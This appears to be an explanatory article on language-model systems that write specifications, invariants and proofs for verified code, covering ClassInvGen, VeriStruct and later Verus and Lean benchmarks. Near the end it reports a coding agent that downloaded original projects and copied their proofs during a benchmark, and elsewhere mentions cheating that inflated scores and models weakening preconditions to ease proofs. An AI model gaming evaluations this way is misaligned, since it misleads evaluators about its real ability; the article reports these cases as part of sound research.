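*DafnyPro* (2026) reports 86 per cent with the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and notes that some DafnyBench programs don't compile and that cheating had inflated earlier scores. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, June 2026) reports 92.7 per cent with Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 20 attempts. The same model scored 68.5 per cent in a single attempt, so the feedback from Dafny helped a lot. The paper describes its result as 6.5 points above the previous best, which it takes to be *DafnyPro*'s, but the lead over Claude Opus 4.1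 is about 3.5 points.

Breen and colleagues also gave the model the harder task of writing both the code and the proof for 250 competition problems. Their system solved 56.4 per cent. It solved 75 easy problems, but only 32 of those programs ran within the competition's time and memory limits, partly because Dafny's translation into Python is slow. Sun and colleagues had acknowledged the same gap in Clover, whose annotations can require that an array be sorted but can't easily require that the sorting be fast.

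## Generating specifications for classes and data structures

Clover works on one function at a time, but most programs keep their data in structures that several functions read and change. For example, one function adds an item to a stack, another removes one, and each relies on the other to leave the stack in a valid state. A proof about either function therefore needs a class invariant (a type invariant in Verus), which is a statement that must hold for every object of a data type before and after each public operation.

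In a doubly linked list, for example, every item has links to the next item and the previous one. The invariant is that stepping forward and then back always returns to the starting item. Such invariants are hard to write because the author has to consider every public operation, any of which could break the invariant.

A proof about a data structure also needs an abstract description of the data. People who use a stack care about which items it holds and in what order, and rarely about where the computer stores them. Specifications are much shorter if they treat the stack as a mathematical sequence of items, but then the verifier needs a definition of how the stored data corresponds to that sequence.

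Sun's next two systems address these problems. ClassInvGen generates class invariants and checks them by running tests. VeriStruct generates invariants too, along with an abstraction of the data structure, specifications and proofs.

### How ClassInvGen generates invariants

Sun did this work while interning at Microsoft. Four of her seven co-authors were at Microsoft Research, including Shuvendu Lahiri, who had earlier found weak postconditions in human-written Dafny programs. *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe and colleagues, 2025) first described the method in February 2025, and Sun and colleagues presented it that July in Zagreb, at the second meeting of the symposium where Clover had appeared.

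The research uses C++, a mainstream language with no built-in notation for specifications. GPT-4o writes each invariant as ordinary C++ code that inspects the object and stops the program if the invariant doesn't hold. These checks run with the program, so they can catch a corrupted object but can't prove that corruption never happens.

Sun and colleagues use an AVL tree as their running example. This is a search tree that rearranges itself to stay balanced, and it has three main invariants:

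- Values to the left of a node are smaller than the node's own value, and values to the right are larger.
- The heights of a node's two subtrees differ by at most 1.
- A node's height is 1 more than the height of its taller child.

ClassInvGen first finds the classes that the target class depends on, then works outward from the innermost. For the AVL tree, it starts with the class for a single node. Each new prompt includes the invariants ClassInvGen has already found, and it can leave out the inner classes' code when the whole program is too long for the model.

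GPT-4o then writes invariants and tests in the same response. A test might insert 10, 20 and 5 into a tree and then get its height, but it doesn't include the correct height because it only has to put the object into various states in which a false invariant might fail. ClassInvGen keeps the set of tests that runs the largest share of the program's lines. It then checks each invariant at the start and end of every public operation while those tests run.

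If an invariant fails or doesn't compile, GPT-4o receives the error messages and the tests and tries to repair it. ClassInvGen discards the invariant after three failed repairs.

The pruning relies on the class being correct. If a bug leaves the tree unbalanced, the balance invariant will fail, and ClassInvGen will try to repair or discard it, even though it could have exposed the bug. Sun and colleagues fixed a few bugs in their example programs before the experiments, so their results don't show how often this would happen. They do acknowledge that an invalid test, such as one that removes an item from an empty stack, can also eliminate a true invariant.

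### Passing tests is not proof

The main experiment used nine textbook data structures. Without pruning, GPT-4o wrote about 25 different invariants for each structure over eight responses, and on average 77 per cent passed a separate set of unit tests. After pruning and one round of repair, about 22 remained per structure and all passed. Pruning may have removed some good invariants. All 30 of the queue's unpruned invariants passed the unit tests, but only 20 were left after pruning, before any repairs.

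Sun and colleagues also read the surviving invariants and judged them all correct. That matters more than the 100 per cent pass rate, because their comparison with an older tool, Daikon, shows that false invariants can pass the unit tests. Daikon analyses data from a running program and reports patterns in it. Of the 47 Daikon invariants that passed the unit tests, 7 were false. One was that the items in a vector are always in increasing order. Both sets of tests happened to add items in that order, but a user could add a larger item first.

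Human review can miss errors too. The repaired ordering invariant for the AVL tree, as printed in the paper, requires every value to lie strictly between the smallest and largest values of its type. A valid tree containing either of those two values would fail the check. Few tests would insert them, and a reader could easily overlook the problem.

An invariant can also be true but useless. To measure how much the invariants could detect, Sun and colleagues created mutants, which are copies of the programs with small changes. The unit tests missed 1,057 mutants, and ClassInvGen's invariants caught 118 of these, or 11 per cent. One of them changed the hash table's load factor from 0.75 to −0.75. The tests still passed, but the mutant violated an invariant that required the load factor to be positive.

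The benefit varied a lot between structures. The invariants caught 33 of the 101 missed mutants for the vector and none of the 84 for the AVL tree, even though GPT-4o had found all three of the tree's main invariants. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no check could catch every one.

### The Z3 case study

Sun and colleagues also tried ClassInvGen on seven classes from Z3, a widely used SMT solver. The largest was bdd_manager, a 1,635-line class that manages a compact representation of Boolean functions. ClassInvGen produced 56 invariants for it, and one of Z3's main authors assessed them.

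| Assessment | Distinct invariants |
|---|---|
| Correct and useful | 11 |
| Correct, with limited use | 5 |
| Correct but useless | 16 |
| Incorrect | 2 |

The other 22 were repeats. One useful invariant was that every node's stored index matches its position in the list of nodes. One of the useless ones was that a true-or-false variable is either true or false.

Z3's developers had already written two of the 11 useful invariants. Sun and colleagues removed the function containing them before running ClassInvGen, but Z3's code is public and GPT-4o may have been trained on it. The nine new invariants are therefore better evidence that ClassInvGen can produce useful invariants without copying them. Someone still had to sort through 56 suggestions to find them, though that is probably much less work than writing them from scratch. The class's existing unit tests also caught both incorrect invariants.

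### How VeriStruct works

VeriStruct aims to produce proofs, and extends AutoVerus, an earlier tool that used language models to write Verus proofs for single functions. Sun and colleagues first released the VeriStruct paper on 28 October 2025 and presented it in Turin in April 2026 at TACAS, a conference on tools for building and analysing systems.

A user supplies a data structure in Rust and a set of unit tests. VeriStruct leaves both unchanged and adds the annotations that Verus needs. A planner, which is a call to the language model, first decides which of four modules to use:

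1. The view module defines the abstract picture of the data, which Verus calls a view.
2. The type invariant module states what must always be true of the stored data.
3. The specification module writes the preconditions and postconditions, along with any logical functions that they use.
4. The proof module writes loop invariants and hints for the solver.

The planner can skip a module, because some structures have no interesting invariant, and generating one anyway costs money and may introduce errors. Each module uses the model to generate three versions and keeps the one that lets Verus verify the most functions. The prompts include extracts from Verus's documentation, because the models' training data contained little Verus code and they often got its rules wrong.

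VeriStruct then runs a repair loop of up to five rounds. In each round, it takes the most important error that Verus reports and uses the error's wording to choose a repair prompt for that kind of mistake, such as arithmetic overflow or mismatched types. If no specific prompt matches, it uses a general one.

Verus tries to prove that every assertion in the unit tests must hold, rather than running the tests. When a test calls an operation, the proof can use only that operation's specification. If the postconditions are too weak, the proof fails even when the code is right. VeriStruct then finds the operation called just before the failed assertion and prompts the model to strengthen that operation's postcondition.

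### The ring buffer example

A ring buffer stores a queue in a fixed array and wraps around to the beginning when it reaches the end. The variable "head" gives the position of the oldest item, and "tail" gives the next free position. If the array has five slots, numbered 0 to 4, with head at 3 and tail at 1, the queue consists of the items in slots 3, 4 and 0, in that order. The code treats the buffer as full when moving tail forward by one would bring it to head, so one slot always stays empty and the array holds at most four items.

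In Sun and colleagues' finished version, the view is a pair containing the sequence of queued items and the array's capacity. It joins the two pieces of a wrapped queue and hides head and tail, so a specification can describe adding an item as appending it to the sequence. is_full returns true exactly when the sequence's length is the capacity minus 1. The type invariant requires head and tail to be valid slot numbers and the array to have at least one slot.

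The model sometimes began with a much worse view, consisting of the whole array, the head and the tail. Verus accepts this view, but it only copies the stored data, so every later specification has to handle the wraparound. VeriStruct therefore adds a step that prompts the model to reconsider the view and use fewer, more abstract parts.

The model sometimes chose a simpler view than human experts did. For a bitmap, which packs bits into 64-bit blocks, the experts represented the data as a list of blocks, each with its own list of bits. The model used a single list of bits and avoided several helper functions.

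The model made another mistake in the ring buffer when specifying enqueue, the function that adds an item. Its postcondition correctly said that enqueue succeeds exactly when the old buffer was not full, but it called is_full, which is ordinary executable code. Verus allows only purely logical functions in specifications, and the matching repair prompt explains this rule. In one run, the model responded by writing a logical version, is_full_spec, which compares the sequence's length with the capacity minus 1, and used that instead.

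### VeriStruct's results

Sun and colleagues tested VeriStruct on eleven Rust modules, including a tree-based map, a read-write lock and the ring buffer. They compared it with a baseline that prompted a model for all the annotations at once and passed back any errors, and with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, which could run Verus itself.

| System | Model | Modules fully verified, of 11 | Functions verified, of 129 |
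|---|---|---|---|
| VeriStruct | OpenAI o1 | 10 | 128 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 102 |
| Simple baseline | OpenAI o1 | 4 | 52 |

The 129 functions include the test functions. VeriStruct failed on only one function, which was in a module for the nodes of a search tree. VeriStruct took between 18 seconds and about 12 minutes per module.

The baseline and VeriStruct both used o1, so the large gap between their results is good evidence that the workflow helped that model. It doesn't show which part helped, because the baseline lacked the documentation extracts, the separate modules and the specialised repairs.

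The comparison with Claude Code is harder to interpret because the two systems differ in both model and workflow. VeriStruct's lead is more impressive because Claude Code used the newer model, Sonnet 4.5, but Sonnet 4.5 could still be worse than o1 at this task. Running both systems on the same model would have isolated the effect of the workflow.

### What "verified" means when tests stand in for intent

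When VeriStruct succeeds, Verus has proved that the code satisfies its specifications for every input they allow, and that those specifications imply the assertions in the unit tests. This is a much stronger guarantee than passing the tests. However, a model wrote the specifications after reading the code, so the tests may be the only independent evidence of what the user wanted.

Programmers often leave one slot of a ring buffer empty, for example, because otherwise head and tail would be equal both when the buffer is empty and when it is full. But suppose a user wanted a five-slot buffer to hold five items. The model would probably still specify that the buffer is full at four items, since that is what the code does, and Verus would prove it. A test that adds five items and asserts that the fifth succeeds would expose the mismatch. VeriStruct would try to strengthen the postcondition, the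 code wouldn't satisfy the stronger version, and the run would fail. Without such a test, VeriStruct would report success.

A model can also make a proof easier by writing a precondition that excludes difficult inputs, and only a test that uses those inputs would reveal the problem.

Clover's tests were also limited, but Clover could compensate by comparing the annotations with the English description, which VeriStruct doesn't do. Sun and colleagues counted the functions VeriStruct verified, but they didn't measure how much wrong behaviour its specifications would permit. They could have done so using mutants, as in ClassInvGen, or altered outputs, as in Lahiri's work.

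They acknowledge that thorough tests take a lot of work to write and plan to have language models generate them. This could cover more unusual cases, but it could also weaken the evidence, because tests that a model derives from the code may record what the code does instead of what the user wanted.

*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that a specification inferred from a function's code alone can record a bug as intended behaviour. (The first author is Youcheng Sun, not Chuyue Sun.) Its system, BMC-Agent, also draws evidence from what the function's callers pass in, what they check beforehand and how they use the result.

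In one BMC-Agent example, a function reads four bytes without checking that four are available. The language model first generates only the precondition that the address must not be null, but a model checker finds an input that satisfies it and still breaks the function. Since every caller in the program already ensures that four bytes are available, BMC-Agent adds this as a precondition. Callers outside the program might not ensure this, so the evidence from existing callers has gaps too.

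### General agents and hand-built workflows

VeriStruct beat a general coding agent in 2025, but stronger models have since made hand-built workflows less necessary for writing proofs. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches most directly. Shan Lu, who co-wrote VeriStruct, also worked on it. The benchmark has 849 proof tasks from eight real systems written in Rust and verified with Verus. The team ran several models in a general coding agent and in a workflow with more than 16 specialised components, which added about 15,600 lines of Python to AutoVerus.

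| Model | General agent | Hand-built workflow |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 17% | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94% | not run |

The workflow helped the weaker models, but the stronger ones did better when they could explore the code and run Verus freely. However, the workflow was limited to 20 steps or 20 minutes per task, and with Sonnet 4.5 it cost about $1.50 per task, compared with $5.60 for the general agent. Some of the general agent's lead may come from spending more.

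These tasks also included the statements of any lemmas (helper results) that human experts had used to break up the proof. When Yang and colleagues removed these statements from the 460 tasks that had them, Opus 4.5's success rate fell from 92 to 87 per cent, and its average cost rose to $52 per task. On the hardest project, it proved only 41 per cent.

Silva, Afonso and colleagues repeated this harder test with newer models in *SeVerus* (November 2026). OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-6 Sol, proved 52 of 60 sampled targets without the original lemmas, on a budget of $5 per attempt. They also divided each target into levels, each giving the agent less of the human proof than the last, and the agent reliably solved only 35 per cent of these levels. This figure is lower because a few very long proofs account for most of the levels, and all eight failures were among the long proofs. The study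 didn't test a hand-built workflow. In an earlier trial with internet access, the agent had downloaded the original projects and copied their proofs in 11 attempts, so the researchers discarded that trial and cut off internet access.

Results in Lean are mixed. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) found that a plain agent with GPT-5.4 solved 95 per cent of 423 tasks. A structured search, in which a coordinating agent could branch from the work of several others, solved more of the medium-difficulty tasks at lower cost, but the plain agent did better on the hardest ones, where long uninterrupted work mattered most. Tan raised the pass rate on a small trial set from 46.2 to 69.2 per cent by having the same model break problems into parts instead of repairing its answer directly, though direct repair is probably a weaker baseline than Yao's plain agent.

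Specialised systems are still producing useful proofs. *KVerus* (2026) describes a workflow that verified 23 previously unverified functions in Asterinas, an operating system written in Rust, and the project's developers reviewed and accepted the proofs. *KVerus* argues that knowledge of the particular repository was necessary. However, a general agent may be able to find much of this knowledge by reading the repository. Yang and colleagues also report that, for another operating system, language models completed 33 proofs that human experts had not yet finished.

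When the specifications are provided, a strong model in a general agent now seems to be at least as good at writing proofs as a hand-built workflow, though often more expensive. VeriStruct's task was broader because it also had to generate the view, the type invariant and the specifications. VeruSAGE-Bench and SeVerus supply the specifications and test only the proofs. Yang and colleagues say they have no evidence that models are good at breaking a project's overall goal into the right specification for each function.
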